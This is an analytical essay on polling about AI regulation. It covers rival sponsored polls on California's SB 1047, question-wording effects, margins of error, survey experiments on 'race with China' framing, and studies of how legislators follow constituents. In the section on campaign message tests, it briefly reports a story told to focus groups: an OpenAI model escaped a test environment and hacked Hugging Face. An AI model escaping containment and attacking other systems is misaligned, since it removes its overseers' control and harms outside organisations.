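The client matters more than the polling firm here. A month after polling for TechNet, Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters for Tech Oversight, a critic of the large technology companies. Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) shows that 69 percent agreed AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities. In TechNet's poll, 55 percent were optimistic that AI tools would have a positive effect on their lives. The two findings are compatible, and each is useful to the client that commissioned it.

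### The rival polls on SB 1047

The sharpest conflict between sponsors' polls came in 2024, over SB 1047, the California safety-testing bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. Polls taken within a few months of each other found support among Californians ranging from 28 to 77 percent.

The lowest figure comes from a poll that the California Chamber of Commerce promoted just before the legislature's final votes. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, reported that 28 percent of 1,005 likely voters supported the bill and 46 percent opposed it. His firm, Bold Decision, first told respondents that AI could bring California up to 11 million new jobs, then described a law under which small start-ups might pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". The question didn't mention safety tests or any danger from AI.

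The AI Policy Institute asked 1,000 Californians about SB 1047 in July. It described the bill's safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, then gave supporters' warnings of cyberattacks and biological weapons and opponents' warnings of "red tape" and companies leaving the state. The institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59 percent in favour and 20 percent against. A second poll in August, reported in the institute's *Poll*, found 65 percent in favour and 25 percent against.

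Critics objected that the AI Policy Institute had slanted its questions, so in September it wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, then a researcher sceptical of AI regulation. It listed what SB 1047 required and gave the opponents' case that the bill would harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies. According to the institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, 62 percent of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

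The joint poll provides the best evidence in the group because a critic helped write it. Its result is almost the same as that of the institute's own poll, so slanted wording probably doesn't explain the majority. But the lead fell from 37 points to 15 when respondents read who stood on each side, with Elon Musk and *The Los Angeles Times* among the supporters and Nancy Pelosi among the critics.

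Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported support at the high end of the range. The group, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned a national survey in which 80 percent of registered voters wanted Newsom to sign it. It also cited an earlier poll that found 77 percent support in California. Both figures are at least 15 points above the joint poll's, so a legislator would have been wise to discount them too.

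The SB 1047 polls also produced seemingly conflicting answers about federal and state power. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent thought AI policy was "best addressed" at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 34 percent wanted only the federal government to act. Many Californians seem to have preferred a federal law but been unwilling to wait for one.

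### Eight questions about federal oversight

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey contains eight questions on roughly the same subject, federal oversight of the most advanced models. Support ranges from 59 to 78 percent. The first five questions in the table offered a choice between two approaches, while the last three each asked whether respondents supported or opposed a single proposal.

| Question | For oversight | Against | Democrats for | Republicans for |
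|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 82% | 77% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 74% | 62% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 76% | 64% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 70% | 62% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 67% | 61% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 72% | 72% |
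| A formal review process set up by executive order | 65% | 19% | 64% | 66% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 56% | 65% |

The 19-point range may reflect differences in both framing and policy. The question that drew 78 percent support mentioned no drawbacks to guardrails and compared them with a regime in which only users, never developers, are held responsible for illegal activity. The question that drew 59 percent included critics' warnings about government influence over private companies and slower American development. Naming these drawbacks may well have lowered support. But the first question was about a set of binding duties and the second was about a testing programme already under way, and people may like the first policy more.

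The institute also did not assign the questions to different groups at random. Its report mentions "split-sample experiments", but the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) show that the whole sample, 1,006 or 1,007 people, answered each of the eight questions. Because everyone saw every version, earlier questions may have affected the answers to later ones.

Two of the institute's survey questions come closer to isolating a single change, because both described the same temporary ban on building more powerful AI. The ban was chosen by 63 percent of respondents when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21 percent when it was mandatory guardrails. The 42-point drop must come mainly from the change in the alternative. TechNet's respondents may likewise have been reacting to the prospect of fifty sets of rules.

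The party differences could suggest that talk of security persuades Republicans and talk of cooperation persuades Democrats. Republicans were more favourable than Democrats to export controls on AI (72 percent to 61), national security testing (65 to 56) and cybersecurity rules to keep foreign governments out of AI companies (71 to 65). Democrats were more favourable to shared safety standards with other countries (55 to 49), a question that included opponents' warning that China would carry on without restrictions.

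There are two reasons to doubt this. When the institute asked about keeping AI "out of the hands of America's enemies", 77 percent of Democrats chose that goal, compared with 74 percent of Republicans. And the question on national security testing began by describing work the federal government was already doing with AI companies. In June 2026 that meant Trump's government, and 94 percent of the Democrats in the sample disapproved of Trump, so they may have been reacting to his administration's role more than to the testing itself.

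### What the margin of error allows

Some of these party gaps may be due to chance. For a random sample of n people, the 95 percent margin of error on a share near half is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ n), which is ±3.1 points for 1,007 people. The institute reported ±4.2 points, so after weighting, the survey was about as precise as a random sample of 540 people (0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.042)² ≈ 540).

Weighting causes the loss of precision. Pollsters count some respondents more heavily to make the sample match the electorate, so those few people's answers have more influence on the result. Rosenblatt reported a margin of ±3.09 points for 1,005 Californians, which is exactly what the formula gives for an unweighted random sample, while the institute reported ±5.2 for 1,000. His poll only looks more precise because the institute reported its margin more candidly.

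Comparisons between parties rest on even smaller samples. The June 2026 sample had 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. If weighting reduced each group's effective size by the same proportion, the effective samples were about 195 and 183 people, and the margin of error on the difference between the parties is roughly ten points. The 11-point gap on export controls slightly exceeds that margin, but the nine-point gap on national security testing falls just short of it. The six-point gaps on cybersecurity and international standards could easily be due to chance.

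The same arithmetic undermines some of the institute's claims. Its report calls partisan differences "negligible", but a poll this size can't distinguish no gap from one of several points. The report also describes the gap on export controls as the widest in the study, although 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans preferred the ban to no regulation, a difference of 17 points.

Even the ten-point figure is optimistic, because it accounts only for chance. The institute used an opt-in panel of people who had signed up to take online surveys, rather than a random sample of the population. Weighting can correct for having too many women or graduates, but not fully for the ways in which people who take surveys differ from people who don't.

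### Agreement, weak opinions and inattention

Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. YouGov notes the concern that agree/disagree questions inflate support, especially among people who know little about a subject or have no strong view of it. Many people are in that position on AI policy.

Sponsors on both sides use agree/disagree questions. TechNet gave respondents a long series of statements, nearly all favourable to a national standard or critical of state rules, and majorities agreed with every one. The three highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's survey also come from agree/disagree questions, including the 86 percent who wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, which the institute put on its first page. That figure is probably too high, though support for an off switch is surely high in any format, since 78 percent chose guardrails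 in a question that didn't ask for agreement.

Careless respondents make agreement bias worse. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* re-examined Hill and Roberts's experiments on this bias and traced one odd pattern to inattentive and fraudulent panel members. Attention checks, which test whether respondents are reading, didn't fully solve the problem. The AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed such checks, which should help but won't remove all the error.

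Weak opinions are harder to detect because polls record guesses and firm beliefs in the same way. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to address this by first briefing people with arguments that experts from both sides have reviewed. In the summer of 2025, it asked 1,202 adults about the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, and between 77 and 84 percent found the arguments for it convincing. These shares add up to well over 100 percent, so many people found arguments on both sides convincing.

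Respondents still firmly favored regulation. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79 percent wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81 percent in March 2024. Annenberg's surveys suggest that individual opinions are less stable than these totals. Annenberg questioned most of the same people twice, about four months apart, and their two answers on AI's likely effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64. The share expecting a negative effect barely changed, from 42 percent to 39. Individual shifts in opinion seem to largely cancel out, so a legislator can rely more safely on the broad majority for regulation than on any one voter's continued support.

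### Reading a poll on AI policy

1. Find the full questionnaire and compare it with the press release, including who answered each question.
2. Look at the losing option. If few people would defend it, a large majority for the other side means little.
3. Check for a "not sure" option. Without one, expect the headline to include many people who have no opinion.
4. Read the questions that came earlier, especially any that mention China, children or a political party.
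5. Be wary of agree/disagree figures, and more so when the statement reads like a slogan.
6. In a poll of about 1,000 people, ignore party gaps under ten points unless other polls repeat them.
7. Find out what the sponsor campaigns for, then look for a poll that its opponents paid for or helped to write.

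## Experiments on what race framing does to voters

Comparing polls can't show how much the threat of a Chinese lead reduces support for safety rules. RMG Research found far less support for caution than Gallup had, but the two firms also used different questions and samples. The two Change Research surveys that Swartz describes differed in both wording and year.

In a survey experiment, researchers recruit one sample and a computer randomly assigns each person to read one of several texts. The groups therefore start with about the same mix of Republicans, pensioners, anxious people and people who weren't paying attention. If 65 percent of one group supports safety tests, but only 58 percent does in a group that first read that the tests would help China, then the China text lowered support by seven points, allowing for chance differences between the groups.

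Random assignment also reduces a problem with opt-in panels. If panel members favor regulation more than the public does, they will do so in every group, and the error mostly disappears when researchers subtract one group's answer from another's. Researchers still have to assume that panel members react to an argument roughly as other people do. The experiments also measure the effect of a text that people read once, about a minute before answering. Voters in a campaign hear arguments many times, usually with replies, and often from politicians they already like or dislike.

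### An arms race that everyone had read about

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, ran the experiment that comes closest in subject, several years before ChatGPT. They showed 2,000 Americans a paragraph according to which leading analysts believed that "an AI arms race is beginning", with the United States and China investing billions in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing else. Three other groups each read a short news article as well:

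- a pro-nationalist article, in which a senior National Security Council official supported heavy investment to stay ahead of China
- an article on the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk
- a "common humanity" article on the same risk, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that America should work hard to cooperate with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if it had to give up some of its advantages.

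On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. Only the Musk article clearly changed answers, by lowering agreement with more military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report a 27 percent drop without explaining the unit. They report other effects as points on an agreement scale, so they probably mean a modest drop of 0.27 points, not a loss of 27 percentage points in support.

The pro-nationalist article made no clear difference, but this doesn't show that the race argument is ineffective. The control group had also read that a race was under way, so anyone inclined to respond to that news had already done so. Zhang and Dafoe measured the effect of extra articles on people who had already heard about a race. To measure the effect of race framing itself, they would have needed a group that read nothing about one.

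Their groups were also fairly small, at about 500 people each. With a yes-or-no question, groups of that size give an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of about nine points, and a much lower chance of detecting smaller ones. The pro-nationalist article could easily have moved opinion by four or five points without the experiment detecting it.

In *Additional data analysis results*, an appendix to the study, Zhang and Dafoe checked whether the articles had made people avoid the questions and found that they hadn't, since between 12 and 14 percent of every group answered "don't know". The appendix also gives the correlation between people's ratings of military spending and cooperation, where −1 would mean that wanting more of one policy always went with wanting less of the other. The correlation was −0.12 in the group that read the Musk article and −0.06 in the control group. Zhang and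 Dafoe take this as a sign that the Musk article made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives, but with groups this size the difference could easily be chance. In every group, people's views on military spending barely predicted their views on cooperation, which fits the later polls where many people wanted both safety and a lead.

In another experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned people to rate either American or Chinese AI research. About 46 percent of those asked about American research rated it above average or the best in the world, compared with 52 percent of those asked about Chinese research. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that researchers test how accurate information about the two countries would affect public opinion.

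### Asking about China first

The largest reported shift comes from a survey without random assignment. Two firms, one of them former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich's, surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024 for America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat*. They first asked whether respondents preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development.

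The pollsters next told respondents that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. Forty-three percent chose a Chinese lead, and 36 percent chose rapid development at home. The pollsters then asked whether people trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI, and 74 percent had no trust in it. After that, they repeated the original question.

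| Voters | As quickly as possible: before | After | Limits: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19% | 33% | 66% | 50% |
| Republicans | 19% | 35% | 66% | 50% |
| Democrats | 24% | 36% | 64% | 50% |
| Independents | 14% | 26% | 67% | 51% |
| Baby boomers and older | 14% | 30% | 73% | 52% |
| Generation Z | 34% | 35% | 55% | 53% |

Republicans' and Democrats' views shifted by similar amounts and ended up almost the same. That was before Trump made beating China the centre of his AI policy, and by 2026 Politico found a clear party difference on falling behind China. The youngest voters' views barely changed. They were also the least worried about China, with only 23 percent considering a Chinese lead the greater risk.

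America's New Majority Project describes the result as 14 percent of Americans changing their minds. That is a net figure, so more than 14 percent may have switched one way while others switched the other way. The change is far too big to be sampling error, because the same people answered both times. No one can tell how much of it came from the thought of a Chinese lead.

Everyone got the same questions in the same order, so there was no comparison group that skipped the China questions. Some people change their answer when they hear a question twice because they take the repetition as a hint. Here the hint was fairly obvious, since the repeated question began with "Now" and came straight after two questions about the Chinese Communist Party. People who had just called a Chinese lead the greater danger may also have changed their answer to sound consistent. But some people who had already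 chosen limits may have been reluctant to contradict themselves, which would have made the shift smaller. TechNet's before-and-after questions on a national AI policy had the same flaw.

The pollsters could have fixed this at no extra cost by asking half the sample about China and the other half about something unrelated, then asking everybody the policy question once. The 14-point effect probably overstates what the race argument does in ordinary politics, because voters heard it presented as fact and without a rebuttal. Even after hearing it, half of them still wanted limits.

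Support held up better in a 2025 survey by the Program for Public Consultation, where people read arguments for and against an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The arguments against the ban included the claim that restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Between 60 and 64 percent found the arguments against the ban convincing, but 74 percent favoured it after reading both sides, compared with 81 percent the year before. This survey also had no group that skipped the arguments, so it can't show how much the upper-hand argument reduced support.

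The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full wording of the arguments against rules on testing AI programs that make decisions about loans or jobs, which didn't mention China. About 60 percent of respondents, including 65 percent of Republicans and 57 percent of Democrats, were convinced by the argument that caution would hurt innovation and lose many of AI's benefits. The most convincing argument in both parties was that the tests would let federal bureaucrats build their own bias into AI programs, which persuaded 73 percent of Republicans and 69 percent of Democrats. Opponents of AI rules may do better by appealing to distrust of government than to fear of falling behind, though only a randomised comparison of the two could confirm that.

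### Choosing between whole packages of rules

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature affects their choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

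Proposals that put safety first won 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. The 12-point average understates the preference for safety because it includes the roughly 43 percent of pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim couldn't affect the choice. Dividing 12 by the remaining 57 percent gives a gap of about 21 points, which means that safety beat innovation by roughly 60 to 40 when the two competed.

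That is still much closer than Gallup's 80 to 9. One reason is that people judged whole proposals, so someone who wanted safety might reject a safety proposal because technology firms had written it. Lundgren and Tallberg's main analysis also included people who had failed an attention check, and careless choices pull any result towards 50–50.

Americans, the British and the Germans were among the people who most preferred safety. In China the preference was too weak to distinguish from chance. Being on the left or the right made no difference to which rules people wanted. People with degrees, high incomes and professional jobs, a group that includes most legislators, leaned less strongly towards safety than everyone else.

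Overall, people in the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones, most clearly for military AI and only modestly for workplaces and policing. But Americans had no clear preference, and the Chinese preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute these exceptions to competition, because the two countries have the most to lose by sharing control. That is plausible, but researchers can't assign nationality at random, and Americans and Chinese differ from Brazilians and Germans in many ways besides their countries' position in AI.

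The proposals did not mention China or any other rival. "Strengthening technological innovation" is milder than politicians' talk of beating China, and a person who chose safety over innovation in December 2025 might have chosen differently if innovation had meant keeping ahead of China. The experiment is good evidence that Americans lean towards safety when China isn't mentioned, but it didn't measure how mentioning China would affect their choices.

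For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv showed pairs of proposed global AI agreements to 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China, in the summer of 2024. The leader of each agreement varied at random among the United Nations, the European Union, the United States, China, and India and Brazil together. People generally preferred agreements led by the UN and agreements with more countries. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public sees AI mainly as a contest for national control. But each choice was between two global agreements, so the experiment doesn't show how many Americans would prefer no agreement.

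### Arguments about AI and party loyalty

If the race argument works on voters as most political arguments do, each party's supporters should adopt their own side's version of it, and the two sides should move apart. By late 2024, voters had not divided this way over AI. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason through an experiment with a preregistered analysis plan and 11,418 participants in the United States, Germany and Italy. One group read an optimistic made-up political statement about AI and automation, another a pessimistic one and a third a balanced one, while a control group read none.

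The share of people who thought politicians should intervene rose by 6.7 points after the pessimistic statement and fell by 2.6 points after the optimistic one. The pessimistic statement had the most effect on people who started with a favourable view of the technology, and the optimistic statement on those who started with an unfavourable one, so the two groups' views moved closer together. The optimistic and balanced statements also reduced the share of people willing to sign a petition on the subject by about three points.

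Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had left AI alone. A party wants issues that rouse its own supporters and separate them from the other side's, and in late 2024 AI did neither. But the finding is a poor guide to the politics of 2026, because the statements concerned jobs and economic growth, with no mention of China, and the participants answered before Trump returned to office and took a side. Surveys on the subject may also overstate people's willingness to act, since nearly 43 percent of participants said they would sign a petition and about 3 percent did.

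Toscano and Stone told each participant about one Democratic or Republican candidate for Congress with one position on AI, both chosen at random. The positions were making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, and speeding up permits for the power plants that data centres need. Participants then said whether the position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

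Support for liability helped candidates of both parties. Support for limiting state regulation hurt Republican candidates among voters of both parties in the states that Trump had won most heavily, but did them no harm elsewhere. Toscano and Stone warn readers to be cautious about people's reports of their own vote-switching, but the comparison between positions is sound because respondents were randomly assigned to hear them. The experiment is less useful for judging the race argument, because none of the candidates gave a reason for their position. A real Republican who supports preemption would say that fifty sets of state rules help China, and the experiment doesn't show how many voters that argument would win back.

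In the same survey, Toscano and Stone asked everyone to react to anonymous quotations. One was from David Sacks, who wanted to do "everything we can to help our companies win" and get rid of red tape. About 35 percent agreed with it and 21 percent disagreed. More people, 44 percent, agreed with a quotation in which Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called AI a threat to working people. Everyone saw all the quotations, in random order, so the survey can't show whether reading Sacks changed what anyone thought about AI rules.

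### Campaign message tests

Political professionals run many randomised tests. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* draws on survey experiments run between January 2025 and March 2026. The experiments measured how much each of more than 1,000 short campaign-style videos raised support for Democrats. Videos that combined AI with economic populism did better than videos on other topics. In the firm's example, the speaker promises a guaranteed job to anyone who loses theirs to AI and says corporations and billionaires will pay for it. These tests measure support for a party, which a video can raise without changing anyone's view of safety rules.

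Blue Rose Research asked about international competition only in an ordinary poll question. In March 2026, 58 percent preferred to help workers who lose their jobs to AI, and 20 percent preferred incentives for tech companies so that America would outcompete the rest of the world. Trump voters preferred helping workers by 50 to 24 percent. The competition option also included companies profiting "while eliminating jobs in the US", and this wording accounts for much of its low support.

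Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is closer to the subject, though its evidence is qualitative. The firm held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. Some conservative men worried that if America regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, but America's New Majority Project found that three in four voters didn't trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep one. The two findings are compatible if voters want an agreement that doesn't depend on trust, but neither the focus groups nor the poll covered inspections.

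Between the rounds, Engagious replaced its quotations from Musk, Altman and Amodei, whose warnings had not persuaded conservatives, with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Conservatives then took the risk of catastrophe much more seriously. Different people took part in each round and several parts of the script changed, so the rounds don't measure the story's effect. Still, the race argument's persuasiveness may depend on recent events as well as on other arguments, so an experiment run before a well-known incident may give a different answer from one run after it.

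Rivalry may also make voters more willing to accept sacrifices, including those that rules impose. In *Public Opinion and National Security*, a doctoral thesis with survey and natural experiments from Britain, Taiwan and Israel, Singer (2024) argues that people become more willing to bear economic costs when an adversary competes with them over technology. Singer didn't study AI rules or Americans, but if the pattern holds in the United States, a politician could cite competition with China to argue for export controls or security requirements for AI companies as easily as to oppose regulation.

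A few tiny pilots have tested fictional crises and similar exercises. In one, 42 members of an online discussion group estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between America and China over the next century, such as a joint pause in AI development. About half had first imagined being a president whose advisers wanted to bomb China after a Chinese AI breakthrough, and their estimates were five to nine points higher than the others'. These estimates don't measure support for cooperation, since a person can think a treaty more likely without wanting it more. Two other pilots, with about 40 Americans each, asked about attitudes to cooperation. One used a similar crisis, and the other asked people to think through whom they would trust with sole control of a superintelligent AI. Neither found a significant change, but groups of 20 are too small to detect anything except a very large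 effect.

### The experiment that is missing

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a randomised test of how the race argument affects voters' support for AI safety rules. Such a test wouldn't be hard to run. A firm would ask every participant once whether they support or oppose a law requiring companies to pass independent safety tests before releasing their most powerful AI models, with "not sure" as an option. The firm would randomly assign what each participant reads just before the question.

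| Group | Text before the question | Use of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No argument | None | Shows support when nobody has argued either way |
| Cost | Strict rules would slow American AI companies down | Against "no argument", shows the effect of any warning about cost |
| Cost and China | Strict rules would slow American AI companies down and let China take the lead | Against "cost", shows what China adds |
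| Cost, China and reply | The same, followed by the best answer to it | Against "cost and China", shows how much support a reply restores |

Existing polls lack a "cost" group. Without one, a fall in support could be due to the mention of China or just to the news that rules have a cost. The group also helps address RAND's question of whether Americans care about competing with China or about leading in a promising technology, because people with the second motive should react almost as strongly to the cost warning alone.

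The reply would need to be as careful as the argument. It could include Scott Alexander's estimate of how little safety rules would cost, and point out that China regulates AI too. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), China dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI but still requires companies to file their algorithms and undergo security assessments. An honest reply would add that those rules also enforce the government's "core socialist values", so they aren't quite safety rules in the American sense.

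How many people would it take to detect a 5-point effect? The usual formula for comparing two groups is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, p₁ and p₂ are the shares supporting the law in the two groups, and d is their difference. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. If support is 52.5 percent in one group and 47.5 percent in the other, the experiment needs just under 1,600 people per group, or about 6,300 in all. If the results had to be weighted to match the electorate, and weighting reduced precision as much as it did in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, the total would be closer to 12,000.

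To detect a 5-point difference between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions, a firm would need about four times as many people, or 25,000 before any weighting. Each party is roughly half the sample, which doubles the variance of its estimate, and subtracting one party's effect from the other's doubles the variance again. A survey of 25,000 is large, though smaller than the one Gallego and colleagues ran.

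Researchers can reduce the number of respondents they need by questioning the same people a few weeks earlier and adjusting for their first answers. If the two answers had a correlation of 0.64, as in Annenberg's repeated surveys, each group could be about two-fifths smaller. A third interview a month later would show whether any effect had lasted, which matters more to a legislator facing an election than people's immediate reaction to a paragraph.

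The texts should not name a speaker. Names alone can shift answers, as they seem to have done in the joint poll on SB 1047, and responses to a warning about China from Trump would reflect feelings about Trump as well as China. A separate experiment could attribute the same warning to Trump, a Democrat such as Chuck Schumer, and the head of an AI company, and compare how much each speaker moves the voters who trust them.

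## Studies of how lawmakers form their positions

Voters' views on AI change the law only if legislators act on them. Political scientists have spent more than sixty years studying how closely legislators follow their voters, mostly by looking at votes on subjects such as defence, welfare and taxes. Since 2021, a few have also questioned state legislators and local officials about AI, but most of that research doesn't cover how they vote.

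Speeches are little help in explaining how lawmakers form their positions, because a promise to beat China can go with very different policies. In Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026), Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, points to the coal-fired power plants China is building and warns that America is "on the precipice of losing the AI race". Kentucky is a coal-mining state, so Barr had a reason to favour coal power before AI came up.

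### Votes and opinion at home

The classic study, Miller and Stokes's *Constituency Influence in Congress* (1963), compared what a sample of voters in 116 House districts thought about civil rights, social welfare and foreign policy with how their representatives voted. Miller and Stokes also interviewed the representatives about their own views and what they believed their voters wanted.

The correlation between voters' opinions and representatives' votes was about 0.6 on civil rights, about 0.3 on welfare and close to zero on foreign policy. On civil rights, representatives had a fair idea of what their voters wanted and a strong reason not to defy them. On foreign policy, they looked mainly to the president's administration for guidance.

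Legislators could see AI as either a domestic or a foreign policy issue. If they associate it with jobs and children, this pattern suggests that voters' opinions will have some influence on their positions. If they see it as a contest with China, they may defer to the president. Framing AI as a race could therefore reduce voters' influence without changing their opinions.

Miller and Stokes surveyed only about a dozen voters in a typical district, far too few to measure local opinion well. This sampling error pushes correlations between voters' opinions and lawmakers' positions towards zero, especially on issues where districts differ little. Voters may therefore have had more influence on foreign policy than the study could detect.

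Ronald Reagan's defence build-up is the closest precedent for AI as a security issue. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, compared House members' votes on a series of defence budget measures in Reagan's first year with their constituents' views on defence spending during the 1980 campaign. Members from districts that wanted more spending were more likely to vote for it. From that pattern, Bartels estimated that nationwide demand for a stronger military had added almost $17 billion, or about 10 percent, to the Pentagon's appropriation for fiscal year 1982.

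Voters can affect security policy, at least when they are paying attention. In 1980, Americans were following the hostage crisis in Iran and the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and they did not need classified information to say whether they wanted more defense spending. A law requiring companies to test their AI models is somewhat similar, since voters can have a sensible view of it. Which chips to sell to China is a harder question, and legislators probably feel freer to ignore voters' views on it.

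Reagan and most voters both wanted more defense spending in 1981, whereas Trump has opposed much of the AI regulation that most voters support. Bartels compared districts under the same president, so Reagan's wishes alone can't explain why members from some districts voted for more spending than others. But the study doesn't show how far members would have followed their voters against a president of their own party.

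Many political scientists expect legislators to follow opinion most closely in competitive districts. Lockerbie (1992) calls this the marginality hypothesis, under which fear of defeat makes members court their constituents, but adds that members in supposedly marginal districts may not be especially afraid. Bartels found that close competition, a recent change of party and Reagan's popularity in the district together explained only a small part of the effect of district opinion, and that members in safe seats responded too. Finding no difference between safe and competitive seats in votes on AI therefore wouldn't show that voters had no influence.

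Voters and legislators can also agree because voters adopt their legislator's position. In Broockman and Butler's *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, state legislators sent their constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, and voters often adopted it. Opinions on AI seem open to this kind of influence, given how much individual answers changed between Annenberg's two interviews. If a district agreed with its representative after the representative had campaigned for or against AI rules, a poll showing that agreement wouldn't show who had persuaded whom.

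*How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that state legislators respond to both constituents and national politicians when choosing which issues to take up. Among constituents, politically engaged partisans in their own state have the most influence. On AI this could matter most for Republicans, because Politico found MAGA voters less inclined to choose safety than Trump's other voters. A Republican legislator who hears mainly from the most committed supporters could easily underestimate how much the party's voters care about safety.

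### Legislators who misjudge their voters

Legislators who want to follow their voters can misjudge what those voters think. For their 2018 article *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked several thousand state politicians in 2012 and 2014 what share of people in their districts supported various policies. They compared the guesses with estimates from large surveys. Politicians in both parties overestimated how conservative their voters were, and Republicans were wrong by more than 20 percentage points on some issues. Broockman and Skovron attribute this to conservative citizens contacting their representatives more often, especially in Republican districts.

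If the same error applied to AI, a legislator whose district favoured safety rules by 60 to 40 might believe it opposed them by the same margin, and could vote against the rules while trying to follow opinion. But Broockman and Skovron studied issues with a familiar liberal and conservative side, such as gun control. Many conservatives worry about AI, and they may be the ones writing to legislators about it. No published survey seems to have asked legislators what they think their voters want on AI, so the direction of any error is unknown.

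In *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson tested whether legislators vote differently after learning what their constituents think. In the summer of 2008, they surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with opinion in their districts.

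The random draw makes this stronger evidence of responsiveness than a correlation. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the data to allow for members passing results on to colleagues in the comparison group. If some of that group learned the results this way, simply comparing the two halves could misstate the effect. New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so the size of the effect is uncertain in any case.

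AI fits the conditions of the New Mexico experiment fairly well. Legislators have little experience of how their constituents respond to the issue, and they can learn almost nothing about their own districts from national polls, because a poll of 1,000 Americans includes only two or three people from each U.S. House district. The New Mexico survey had about 150 people for each of the state's 70 House seats, and matching that for all 435 U.S. House seats would take about 66,000 interviews. Even then, the margin of error in each district would be around eight points. A member could see from such a poll that a clear majority, such as 70 percent, wants safety tests, but not which side leads on a close question.

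The comparison is limited because state spending in a special session is a smaller matter than a bill on which the president has taken a side and threatened a veto. A member of Congress who learned that 70 percent of the district disagreed with Trump on preemption might still worry more about a primary challenge than about going against that majority.

### Money and the well-off

In their 2014 article *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the influence of voters, the affluent and organised interests. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each change within four years. When about 20 percent of affluent Americans (those at the 90th percentile of income) supported a change, the government adopted it about 18 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent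 when 80 percent supported it. Once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the opinions of middle-income Americans made almost no difference.

That result doesn't mean that middle-income people usually lose. In a 2017 reply, *When Do the Rich Win?*, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that majorities of the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the fewer than 200 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. So much agreement also makes it hard to determine statistically which group the government was responding to.

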